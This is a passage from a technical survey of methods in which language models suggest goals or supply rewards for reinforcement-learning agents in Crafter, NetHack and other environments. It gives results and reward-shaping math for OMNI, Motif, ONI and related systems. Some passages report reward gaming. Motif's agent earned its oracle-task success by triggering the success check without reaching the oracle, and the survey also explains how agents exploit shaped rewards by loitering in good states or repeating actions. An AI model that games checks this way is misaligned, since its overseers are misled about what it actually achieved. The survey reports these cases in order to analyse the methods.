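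ELLM's prompt contains no information about which skills the agent has mastered. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) added it. OMNI regularly tests the agent on each task and keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one that reacts quickly and one that lags behind. The gap between them measures learning progress, and the agent practices the tasks with the largest gaps. Tasks the agent always completes or always fails show no progress, so the agent doesn't practice them.

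Learning progress can't filter out pointless tasks, though. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can make progress on collecting two, then three, and so on. In OMNI, GPT-3 receives a list of the tasks the agent does well and predicts which others a person would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the chance of practicing a task by 0.001 if GPT-3 predicts it would be boring.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. After 100 million steps, agents trained with OMNI had learned 82 tasks, meaning they succeeded at each at least 20% of the time. Agents guided by learning progress alone had learned 55, and those that practiced tasks at random had learned 4. Among the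 15 interesting tasks, the numbers were 14, 9 and 3. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 kinds of instructions, OMNI agents learned 8 tasks, compared with 4 for learning progress alone and 1 for random practice.

GPT-3's predictions of which tasks were interesting worked almost as well as perfect knowledge. But Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance which tasks counted as interesting, and many boring tasks were recognizable from their wording. The experiment shows that a language model can spot repetition, which is useful but much easier than predicting which unfamiliar skill will be valuable. Because the reward came from the game, a bad prediction could waste practice time but couldn't cause the agent to be rewarded for failing.

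Testing the agent on every task becomes too expensive when there are many thousands. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to predict the agent's success rate from the wording of a goal. It estimates learning progress on goal g as

|C_t(g) − C_{t−N}(g)|

where C_t is the current version of the predictor and C_{t−N} an earlier one. The absolute value means that goals the agent is forgetting also get more practice. Because similar goals have similar representations in the model, success at growing one plant raises the prediction for other plants. The predictor learns from the agent's actual results instead of relying on common sense, and it did poorly when Gaven and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed.

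MAGELLAN was tested in a text world where an agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water, and feed plants to herbivores and herbivores to carnivores. Of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion with no water for the plants, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. Among methods that did not rely on an expert to group the goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. A simpler method that used such groups learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once. The designers of the world supplied every goal, so MAGELLAN did not have to filter out pointless ones.

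In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and let a language model invent nearly everything. The model proposes a task for a simulated robot, then writes code for the surroundings, the reward and a separate test of success. In a second query, a language model compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the model rejected 1 in the second query. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

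The weak point is the generated test of whether the robot has completed a task. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge this, and their answers agreed with the test 72.7% of the time. Errors in the test matter because the system builds new tasks on those it has marked as learned. The paper's measure of overall progress also relies on a language model to decide which tasks are interesting, so it can't show whether people would find the same tasks interesting.

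### Making suggested goals reachable

A sensible goal can still be beyond the agent's reach. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in the game Crafter by having a language model build a graph of prerequisites from the paper that introduced the game and part of its source code. The graph records, for example, that a wood sword requires wood and a table. One model then proposes plans of three subgoals each, a second criticizes them, and a third revises them where necessary. The graph also stores how often the agent has achieved each subgoal, so the plans can move from easy goals to harder ones.

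Their system rewards an agent only if a program that compares the observations before and after each action finds that the expected change took place. After 1 million steps, the agents had a Crafter score of 17.6%, compared with 14.9% for the best agent trained without a language model. The score is an average over the 22 achievements that gives extra weight to rare ones. The system's agents were also the only ones to make iron tools within the first million steps. After 5 million steps they scored 29.6%, still far below the 50.5% of human experts.

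Without a reward for subgoals, the score after 1 million steps was 16.1%, so most of the benefit came from giving the agent the plan as an input. When the agent was rewarded every time it completed a subgoal, instead of once per plan, the score fell to 15.5%, lower than with no subgoal reward. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but they are consistent with the repetition Du and colleagues observed.

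*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) offers a mathematical remedy for such repetition. A language model scores how promising a state s is for subgoal g, written Φ(s, g), and the agent receives the change in that score:

F = γ Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose that picking up a key raises the score from 0.2 to 0.6 and γ is 0.99. Picking it up earns 0.394 and dropping it costs 0.402, so repeating the two gains nothing. The extra reward leaves the best policy under the environment reward unchanged, even if the scores are wrong. The guarantee is useful only when there is an environment reward to preserve, which ELLM agents don't have while they explore.

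Another solution is to change the world so that the agent can reach the goal. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) does this in Craftax, a larger game based on Crafter. Its system, DiCode, uses a language model to write practice levels as code, including the terrain, the starting equipment, some of the rules and a goal. An early level might provide ready-made workstations for crafting iron armor, and a later one might remove them. The system builds on levels that the agent completes some of the time, scoring them by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This score peaks at p = 0.5 and is 0 for levels the agent always or never completes. A level decided by a coin flip would also score highly, although the agent could learn nothing from it.

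Agents trained this way earned an average return of 48.55 in the main game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, an agent trained on the ordinary game. They defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes, which none of the other agents managed. When the language model could choose only the goal and not change the level, the return was 42.82. When it received no information about the agent's abilities, the return was 41.12, no better than ordinary training. In a game that already provides frequent rewards, choosing goals added little by itself, because the agent also needed practice in situations where those goals were within reach.

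Without a large bonus for reaching the level's goal, agents ignored the goal and collected the game's frequent, easy rewards. The language model then received a low success rate, which could mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent hadn't tried. Mitsides and colleagues therefore set the bonus to at least twice the agent's recent average return in the main game.

| Method | Goals that are too easy | Goals that are impossible or too hard | Pointless goals |
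|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Pays for each goal once per episode | Relies on the model's common sense | Relies on the model's common sense |
| Zhang and colleagues | Measures learning progress | Measures learning progress | Model predicts which tasks are boring |
| Gaven and colleagues | Predicts learning progress | Predicts learning progress | No filter |
| Faldor and colleagues | Shows the model learned tasks | Shows the model failed tasks and revises them | Model compares each task with earlier ones |
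| Fan and colleagues | Pays for each subgoal once per plan | Uses prerequisites, a critic and success rates | Takes subgoals from the game's documentation |
| Mitsides and colleagues | Favors levels with middling success rates | Favors the same levels and adds equipment | Builds goals from the game's achievements |

An agent's results can show that a goal is too easy or too hard, but a language model or a human designer has to judge whether the goal is pointless, because the results can't show that.

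### Do language models find the same things interesting as people?

Researchers have mostly assumed that a language model can choose what an agent should explore. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) points out that exploring agents use a language model to determine what is interesting, but no one has compared the model's choices with what people select.

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models' choices of goals with data from 175 people. In their game, players repeatedly choose one of six potions and try to work out its two- or four-ingredient recipe. A surprise test at the end covers all six potions. People gradually learned several recipes and then often practiced them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to find one recipe that worked and keep using it, so they did better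 than people during the game, but their performance dropped sharply in the test. They and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also chose the easier potions more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were closest to people's and its test scores were nearly perfect, but it varied less than people did.

Prompting the models to reason step by step or to act like the human participants changed little. The results also held when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words. Wording can still matter in other settings. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that the names of the available actions bias which ones a language model explores. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents explore only through randomness in their output, not out of curiosity.

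The potion game isn't a direct test of ELLM or OMNI, because the models chose goals for themselves instead of for another agent. Most of the models are also no longer the latest versions, although a follow-up with GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusions. Still, a model that chose goals this way would keep an agent on easy goals it had already reached unless something else, such as ELLM's once-per-episode rule or a measure of learning progress, steered the agent to other goals.

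## How can a language model reward billions of steps of NetHack?

Du and colleagues trained their Crafter agents for 5 million steps, and storing the language model's answers was enough to make that practical. Agents that learn NetHack take billions of steps. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* describes NetHack as a game in which the player explores a dungeon, kills monsters, solves puzzles and gathers equipment to retrieve the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The program generates a new dungeon for every game, and a player who dies has to start over. People can need months or years to master the game.

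*The NetHack Learning Environment*, by Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, turned the game into a test for reinforcement learning agents. Facebook AI announced it in a post, *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020), which stresses that the simulation is fast enough for agents to take billions of steps in a reasonable time.

NetHack runs too fast for a language model to judge every step. Zheng and colleagues ran 480 copies of the game at once and collected about 32,000 steps per second on one machine. Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, ran on a separate GPU and labeled about 810,000 captions in the 19 to 20 hours that an agent needed for 2 billion steps, or about 12 captions per second. At this rate, labeling all 2 billion steps would take about five and a half years. Skipping the 80% to 90% of screens without a message would cut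 that to between half a year and a little over a year.

So the judge can label only a small sample of steps, and something that takes less compute has to supply the reward at all the others. *Motif* collects the labels before the agent starts training, while ONI, Zheng and colleagues' system, collects them as the agent plays.

### Half a million comparisons

Motif has three phases: a language model compares pairs of messages, a small network learns a reward from the comparisons, and an agent trains on that reward.

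To get messages to compare, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues first trained agents on the game score for 1 billion steps. They recorded 100 games after every 100 million steps, so the recordings included both weak and more capable agents. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds, then drew 500,000 random pairs from the roughly 10 million recorded observations. The data included the agents' observations but not their actions or rewards.

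The judge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, was prompted to describe its knowledge of NetHack, analyze the two messages and then choose the one more likely to show progress, or neither. The prompt also included a hint that killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs are good. If the reply contained no valid choice, the software queried the model once more and dropped the pair if that failed too. About 90% of the replies were usable. Pairs of identical messages counted as ties without a query.

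In one of the published replies, Llama 2 preferred a message reporting a staircase up and an orcish helmet to one reporting solid stone. Its stated reason was that the staircase might let the player descend. That reasoning is mistaken because the staircase leads up, but the label is still sensible because a helmet is useful.

### From preferences to a reward

To turn preference labels into values, Motif uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose the reward model gives two observations the values r₁ and r₂. The probability that the judge picks the first is then

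P(1 ≻ 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two values. It is 50% if they are equal, 73% if the first is higher by 1, and 88% if the first is higher by 2.

Training looks for values that make the judge's actual labels as probable as possible. The probability of all the labels together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for the highest probability into a search for the lowest loss. Each pair contributes

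- −log P(1 ≻ 2) if the judge picked the first observation,
- −log P(2 ≻ 1) if it picked the second,
- −½ [log P(1 ≻ 2) + log P(2 ≻ 1)] if it declared a tie.

A tie therefore counts as half a vote for each message. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the loss for a tie is lowest when both are ½. This happens when r₁ = r₂, so training on ties moves the values of the two messages closer together.

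The derivative of the loss with respect to r₁ − r₂ is P(1 ≻ 2) − t, where t is 1 if the judge picked the first message, 0 if it picked the second and ½ for a tie. Training therefore adjusts the values in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. If the judge picked the first message, the derivative is −0.88 when the model gave that message a 12% chance, and training strongly raises r₁ relative to r₂, compared with a derivative of −0.12 when the model gave it an 88% chance.

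Motif's reward model is a small network that reads the message one character at a time. It scores all messages on a single scale, including messages that the judge never compared directly. It can also score a message that wasn't in the data, such as a report of killing a monster that none of the recorded players had killed.

Because the labels determine only differences, the scale has no natural zero. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues subtracted the mean from the values and divided by the standard deviation. Then they applied two more changes to get the reward for a message m:

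r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, otherwise 0

Here N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, and ε is a threshold equal to the median value in the data. The threshold keeps noise in the judge's assessments of the lower half from affecting the agent, but it also removes useful information. The lowest-ranked messages included reports of kicking the player's own kitten and collapsing under a heavy load. These earn 0, the same as every other message in the lower half, so the agent gets no penalty for blunders.

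In the third phase, an agent trains with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on Motif's reward, either alone or in a weighted sum with the environment reward. No language model runs during this phase.

### What the agents achieved

The agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further. Random network distillation, the novelty bonus that Du and colleagues also used for comparison, helped little or not at all. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues also tried giving every message the same value, without a language model, and that version wasn't competitive with Motif either. So the benefit came from the language model's distinctions between messages, not just from rewarding the agent for seeing text.

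The result depends partly on the score, because the recorded games came from agents trained on the score and the prompt mentioned ways to increase it. But the recorded agents didn't have to play well. When Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues discarded all observations from games with scores above 700, performance dropped only slightly. About 100,000 pairs were enough, but the method broke down with a few tens of thousands.

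The score is also a poor measure of progress. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that new monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay near the entrance and collect points by killing weak ones. The score has no upper limit, so an agent that maximized it perfectly would never finish the game. Human players often avoid killing monsters because gaining experience makes the game generate more dangerous ones.

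The agent trained on the score went down the dungeon quickly and died early. The agent trained only on Motif's reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience levels. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues describe this as closer to how people play, and in one respect it clearly was, since the agent killed its own pet in 33% of games, compared with 99% for the agent trained on the score. But the score also gives too much credit for surviving a long time and killing monsters, which makes Motif's result harder to interpret.

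The staircase tasks are better evidence, since an agent can't complete them by staying put. It receives an environment reward of 50 only when it reaches the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon.

| Task | Environment reward alone or with a novelty bonus | With Motif |
|---|---|---|
| Reach level 2 | Learned the task; the novelty bonus gave the best final result | Learned faster, but ended lower than with the novelty bonus |
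| Reach level 3 or 4 | No success | Substantial success, even without the environment reward |
| Find the oracle | No success | About 30% success with both rewards |

The oracle is a character who lives deeper in the dungeon. Before Motif, no method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But the agent got its 30% by learning to trigger the success check without going to the real oracle, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts.

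### Why these rewards speed up learning

Opening a door in NetHack wins nothing by itself, but "The door opens." was among the messages that Motif rewarded most, along with messages about moving a boulder out of the way and finding a hidden passage. Motif rewards opening the door, whereas a novelty bonus would reward the new room behind it and leave the agent to work out that the door led there. Similarly, in the key-and-door room, the judge's labels led to high rewards for picking up the key. The algorithm then has to connect each reward only to the few actions just before it, instead of tracing a reward at the end back through dozens of actions.

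In reinforcement learning, the standard measure of how promising a situation is is the value function, V(s), the return an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows a given policy. Many algorithms estimate V(s) during training, but the estimates are poor until the agent has succeeded a number of times. A judge that recognizes promising situations can provide a similar measure from the start.

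In three domains, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues compared rewards derived from a language model's preferences with value functions from different stages of an agent's training. The correlation rose as the agent improved, and it was higher than the correlation between the environment reward and the value function. In the word game Wordle, they wrote a near-optimal player in code and found that the rewards correlated almost perfectly with its values. The language model's preferences thus resembled the expectations of a skilled player more than those of a beginner. The Wordle result is probably close to the best case, because the game's rules are simple and well known.

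They also describe a way to use such a judgment in theory. Let h(s) be an estimate of how promising state s is, and let λ be a number between 0 and 1. The agent then solves a modified problem with the reward and discount factor

r̃ = r + (1 − λ) γ h(s′) and γ̃ = λγ

where s′ is the next state. With λ = 1, this is the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the new discount factor is 0.891, so a reward 20 steps away counts for 0.10 instead of 0.82. The agent can largely ignore distant events because h already accounts for them.

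If h is exactly the value function V of the best policy, the value of an action becomes r + (1 − λ)γV(s′) + λγV(s′), which equals r + γV(s′), the same as in the original problem. If h is wrong, the agent may learn a worse policy. Only errors in the situations the agent reaches matter, and those situations change as it improves. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues conclude that the estimate needs updating with fresh experience, which Motif doesn't do.

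### Loitering in good situations

Motif also differs from this formula by adding a reward for promising situations without changing the discount factor. The agent is therefore rewarded twice for the same future, first by the judge and again when it gets there. An agent can then earn a high reward by staying in a promising situation and never making use of it.

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 0.6 for each step the agent stands in the open doorway of the key-and-door room. With γ = 0.99, standing there for the rest of a long attempt gives a discounted return of almost 0.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 60. Walking to the green square earns at most 1 and ends the attempt. The best policy is therefore to stay in the doorway, even though the judge is right that it is a good place to be.

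Potential-based shaping, which also stops an agent from repeatedly picking up and dropping a key for reward, removes the incentive to wait in the doorway by rewarding only the discounted change in the score. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a doorway score of 0.6, the agent earns a reward for reaching the doorway but then gets 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.006 for each step it stays there.

Motif's count term solves this differently, by dividing a message's reward by N³ the Nth time it appears in a game. The second appearance earns 1/8 of the original reward, and the third earns 1/27. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never exceeds about 1.2, so an agent that repeats an event forever earns only about a fifth more than an agent that does it once. In the doorway, the agent would earn 0.72 in total, with 0.6 of it at the first step. Dividing by N instead would let the total grow without limit, reaching about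 7.5 times the original reward after a thousand repetitions.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues found that Motif failed when they removed the count term. The judge had favored messages about armor and weapons, which is reasonable for a NetHack player. But the agents' available actions didn't include using those objects, so they got stuck in endless loops trying to. The judge's preferences didn't account for what the agents could do, and the count term kept this mismatch from ruining the training.

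The count term has weaknesses that potential-based shaping doesn't. It isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the environment reward. It also counts exact messages, so killing a newt and killing a gecko have separate counts. Killing a tenth newt earns a thousandth of the reward for killing the first, even if it was necessary.

Counting works poorly where observations rarely repeat exactly, so Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tried to replace it. They had the judge compare short sequences of observations and rank repetitive ones lower. In NetHack, this worked about as well as counting, but only when they collected labels during training and gave the reward model access to past observations. Performance collapsed if either was missing.

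### Labeling while the agent plays

Motif's main practical limitation is that it needs recorded games. Zheng and colleagues note that collecting them took an extra billion steps and required agents trained on the game's score. Someone who turns to a language model because the task has only a sparse reward may have no such score. The labeling also took several days of GPU time before the agent could start training.

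ONI does everything in one run:

1. Several processes play copies of the game and record the messages.
2. The learning process looks up each message in a table of labels. It puts messages without a label into a queue.
3. Another process takes the newest messages from the queue and sends them to the judge, which runs on a separate machine.
4. When the labels come back, the software adds them to the table.
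5. Meanwhile, the learning process keeps updating the agent with whatever rewards are available.

The system is asynchronous, so no part of it waits for the judge. If the judge falls behind, the game continues and some messages go unlabeled. Taking the newest messages first also tends to keep the labels relevant to what the agent is doing now, although Zheng and colleagues chose this order for its simplicity.

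Throughput fell from 32,000 steps per second to 30,000, or to 26,000 when a classifier was trained alongside the agent. The judge labeled at most 0.04% of the observations.

The judge's task is also simpler than in Motif. It labels one message at a time as helpful or unhelpful for making progress in the game. The prompt reserves "helpful" for extremely helpful messages, such as one about killing a goblin and reaching a new experience level, and neutral messages count as unhelpful. Zheng and colleagues also built a version that compares pairs of messages, but it did no better on these tasks. ONI keeps Motif's count term.

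| | Motif | ONI with a lookup table | ONI with a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the judge labels | Before training | During training | During training |
| Source of the messages | Games by agents trained on the score | The agent's own games | The agent's own games |
| Judge's answer | Better message, or a tie | Helpful or unhelpful | Helpful or unhelpful |
| Reward for a message without a label | Estimated by the reward model | 0 | Estimated by the classifier |

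ONI with a classifier matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, and came close on the oracle task. Both methods also trained agents without any environment reward. These agents were measured on experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored, and ONI did better on three of the four. These results are averages over five runs.

The lookup table did almost as well as the classifier. The same helpful messages keep appearing early in the game, so a table soon contains most of those that matter. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, the agent with the lookup table did much worse, while the agent with the classifier did about as well as before. At the usual labeling rate, 1% would be about 8,000 labels for 2 billion steps. A classifier that has learned from one message about killing a monster can recognize others, including messages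 missing from the table, which the table can't reward.

Giving the judge four GPUs instead of one let it label many more captions, but this made no significant difference to the agents' performance either. The judge's speed therefore did not limit their performance in this part of NetHack.

### Does a larger judge help?

The two studies differ on whether a larger judge produces better agents. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Success at reaching the third level rose with the judge's size, and agents succeeded much more consistently on the oracle task with the 70-billion-parameter judge than with either of the smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues reran the original Motif code with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the two on the score and oracle tasks.

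The oracle task was in both comparisons, so the choice of tasks can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 is newer than Llama 2, and its small version probably has enough knowledge of NetHack to label the early game's messages correctly, which would leave little for a larger model to improve. Five runs of a noisy game could also be too few to show a modest difference. Success on the oracle task is also a weak test of the judge's quality, because agents could succeed through the flaw in its success check.

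Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that these tasks require very little judgment. They simplified ELLM, Du and colleagues' method, so that it uses no large language model during training. Their version adds up embeddings of the words in a message and compares the result with a fixed sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. This crude measure often matched or came close to Motif and ONI when combined with the count term, but its success rate was zero on all three tasks where they tested it without that term.

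The crude measure did fail on more specific instructions. It produced nearly identical agents for "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and for the reverse, because the two instructions contain almost the same words, whereas ONI's judge distinguished them. A language model is therefore worth using when the goal depends on the meaning of a sentence, which the standard NetHack tasks barely test. Neither group tested its judges on the later parts of the game, where the messages are rarer and a small model may have learned less about them.

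### Rewards from code at a larger scale

Some of the same researchers have since trained NetHack agents for much longer, mostly with rewards written in code. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 30 billion steps. Their agent has a controller and several sub-policies, each with its own reward. The controller chooses which sub-policy acts and for how long, and learns from the reward for the actual task. These agents did much better than agents with a single policy.

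*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) trained agents for up to 40 billion steps and let the controller mix rewards instead of choosing one at a time. The main reward was for revealing new parts of the map, a measure that *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* recommends in place of the score. The others were for going back up a dungeon level, wearing better armor, eating and gaining experience. None of these four is a good goal by itself. An agent rewarded only for eating would make little progress, but eating is worth rewarding when the agent is about to starve.

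The new agents regularly visited both early branches of the dungeon, while the agents trained for comparison tended to stick to one. The new agents also found the entrance to Sokoban, a set of puzzle levels, about twice as often as the next best agent. Reaching it requires going up a staircase, so an agent that only descends will miss it. Matthews and colleagues' tests suggest that the hierarchy mainly improved exploration, though researchers often justify this kind of hierarchy by saying it helps with long-term planning.

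Computing these rewards takes almost no time, because the simulator already tracks the map, the armor and the food. A judge is more useful where no such variables exist or where nobody has thought of the right rewards. The two approaches can also be combined, since Henaff and colleagues report that their method also works with automatically generated rewards. A controller that learns from the task itself might limit the damage from a judge's mistakes, since it could stop using a reward that didn't help. Motif, by contrast, gives the judge's reward the same weight throughout training.

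Other work from 2026 has moved away from Motif's setup. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) uses Motif as a baseline in symbolic planning tasks. The paper's own agent, which builds a library of reusable concepts with a language model's help, transferred better to new tasks. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents that are themselves language models to play NetHack. The training reward is still the change in game score, but the main measure of success is BALROG's estimate of progress, which draws on records of human games.

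All of these agents are still far from winning NetHack. As of April 2026, Matthews and colleagues knew of no non-human player that had beaten it.

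## Is it better to ask for comparisons or for scores?

Motif's comparisons and ONI's helpful-or-unhelpful labels both produced good NetHack agents, so either format can work. However, the two formats require different kinds of judgment from the language model, and the resulting rewards leave out different information.

A judge that rates finding a few gold pieces as 3 out of 5 has to apply the same scale to hundreds of thousands of other messages, nearly all of which it reads separately. It doesn't need a scale to prefer finding hundreds of gold pieces to finding a few. A simple label also loses this distinction. Zheng and colleagues point out that "helpful" earns the same reward for a few coins as for a rare artifact.

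Scores take less computation to collect than comparisons, and a program can use them without first training a reward model. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* that a comparison roughly doubles what the judge has to read and that each answer conveys little information. When two attempts are about equally bad, the judge often invents a difference. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, let the judge answer "unsure" and discarded those pairs, which wasted the queries.

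### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose a judge prefers an opening door to an empty corridor 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards then differ by about 2. Rewards of 2 for the door and 0 for the corridor fit the judge's choices just as well as 3 and 1, or 102 and 100.

The agent's best behavior depends on which pair of rewards it gets. Suppose opening the door ends the episode and rewards are not discounted. If the reward is 2 for opening the door and 0 for each step in the corridor, ten steps in the corridor add up to 0, so the agent should open the door. If the rewards are 3 and 1, ten steps add up to 10, so the agent should put off opening the door as long as possible.

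Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, work out when adding a constant to every reward causes problems. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c × n to the total for a clip of n steps. If a judge compares two clips of equal length, both totals change by the same amount and the predicted preference stays the same. If all attempts last equally long, the best policy stays the same too. But the best policy can change when attempts can end early, as they do in most tasks with a goal. In one of their grid worlds, every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal. If every reward rises by 2, each step has a reward of +1 and the best policy is never to reach the goal. In experiments with worlds of this kind, agents did catastrophically badly unless the researchers corrected for the shift.

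*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction, which is to treat the episode as continuing forever after it ends, with a reward of 0 at each added step, so that clips can run past the end. Under the rewards (2, 0), opening the door and then doing nothing for a step has a total reward of 2, compared with 0 for two steps in the corridor, so the predicted preference is still 88%. Under (3, 1), the totals are 3 and 2, and the prediction drops to 73%. Labels for such clips can therefore be used to distinguish the two reward functions. This isn't possible with Motif's labels, because its judge compares single messages.

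Researchers can also set the reward's zero point by fixing its average, but *Parenting* (2019) warns that the choice of average affects what the agent learns and has to be tuned for each problem. In its example, the agent gets +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for an irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. If normalization lowers every reward by 0.2, a shortcut that causes the side effect but saves six steps becomes worth taking, because skipping those steps saves the agent 1.2 in reward, which is more than the penalty of 1.

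Motif subtracts the mean over the recorded messages, which turns (2, 0) and (3, 1) into the same reward but makes the position of zero depend on the recordings. If most recorded messages are worse than an empty corridor, the corridor ends up above zero, and only the count term stops the agent from collecting reward by waiting there. The comparison version of ONI has no fixed set of recordings, so it subtracts a running mean over the agent's experience. As the agent improves, that mean is likely to rise, and a message that used to earn reward may stop earning any.

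Scores can have the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge might well give the corridor a 1 and the door a 3, so the agent can again gain reward by waiting. The designer can at least read those scores and change the scale. With yes-or-no labels, an unhelpful step earns exactly 0, so the agent gains nothing by standing in a corridor that the judge labels correctly.

Comparisons can also fail to show how much better one outcome is than another. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this from how often the judge's answers conflict, and a perfectly consistent judge never gives conflicting answers. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10, but a consistent judge prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing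 whether the win is worth 9 or 11. A language model that always returns its most probable answer is consistent in this way, so its labels may carry less information about the size of differences than labels from a group of people who sometimes disagree.

People's preferences between clips can also depend on more than the rewards earned in them. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a wall and ends before the crash, while a second shows a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Adding up the rewards within each clip favors the first, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues therefore model preferences by regret, a measure of how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. In a delivery game, the regret model predicted people's choices better than summed rewards did and led to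 better policies. Prompts that ask a language model which situation shows more progress also concern future prospects more than points already earned. This fits the finding that rewards derived from such answers resemble a skilled player's value function.

### Four formats in four domains

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of formats for training agents. They used Wordle, NetHack, five hard tasks from MiniWoB (a collection of small web pages), and three tasks from MetaWorld, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, kicks a ball into a goal or sweeps a puck into a hole. Llama 3 judged the text, and PaliGemma, a small model that accepts images, judged camera views of the robot. The agents received no reward from the environment, and each result is an average over ten runs.

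| Format | What the agent's reward comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A reward model trained on preference labels | The only format that worked in all four domains |
| Direct score | A number from 0 to 5 | Nearly as good on MiniWoB, much worse on NetHack |
| Embedding similarity | How closely an observation matches a description of the goal | Worst overall |
| Reward code | A program that the language model writes | Depended on the available variables and background knowledge |

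Agents trained on comparisons did about as well as agents trained on rewards designed by people, with an average score of 89.9 compared with 86.3, though the judge had extra training for MetaWorld. On the robot tasks, reward code could do as well as comparisons when GPT-4o had numerical readings of the robot's state and background knowledge about the functions it could use. Agents then succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 5% without the background knowledge. Agents trained on comparisons from the much smaller PaliGemma, which used only images, succeeded 72% of the time.

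The experiment supports comparisons as a default for someone who can't tune the reward for each domain, but it doesn't show that comparing caused the better results. The agent received the direct score unchanged, while the preference labels were first used to train a reward model, which can average out some of the judge's mistakes. With the published "comparison" prompt for the robot tasks, the judge decides in turn whether each image satisfies the task, and the preference comes from those two yes-or-no answers.

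### Judging the game instead of playing it

A language model can also choose the actions itself instead of judging an agent. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a more capable model than either judge. They gave it expert examples, told it to reason step by step, and had it criticize and revise its own plan. Even with this help, it matched the agents trained on comparisons only on MiniWoB and did poorly in the other domains.

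They suspected that GPT-4o didn't know what its actions would do. When they prompted language models to predict the next observation, accuracy was 65% in MiniWoB, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack. A judge doesn't need this knowledge, because it only has to recognize that an open door is better than a closed one, and the agent learns by trial and error which action opens it. But lack of this knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the Wordle results didn't fit the pattern.

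GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are far better at acting, so the measured size of this gap is out of date. Training an agent still has one advantage, which is that the finished policy can act many times per second without calling a language model.

A judge can also lack the knowledge it needs. Agents trained on PaliGemma's judgments to sweep a puck into a hole succeeded only 15% of the time. The model was also bad at predicting captions of the scene, a sign that it didn't understand the images. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues had GPT-4o write captions for images from the task, then trained PaliGemma to produce them. A few passes through about 100 captioned images were enough to greatly improve the agents' success rate. PaliGemma's scores on four general tests of image understanding barely changed, and one of them rose.

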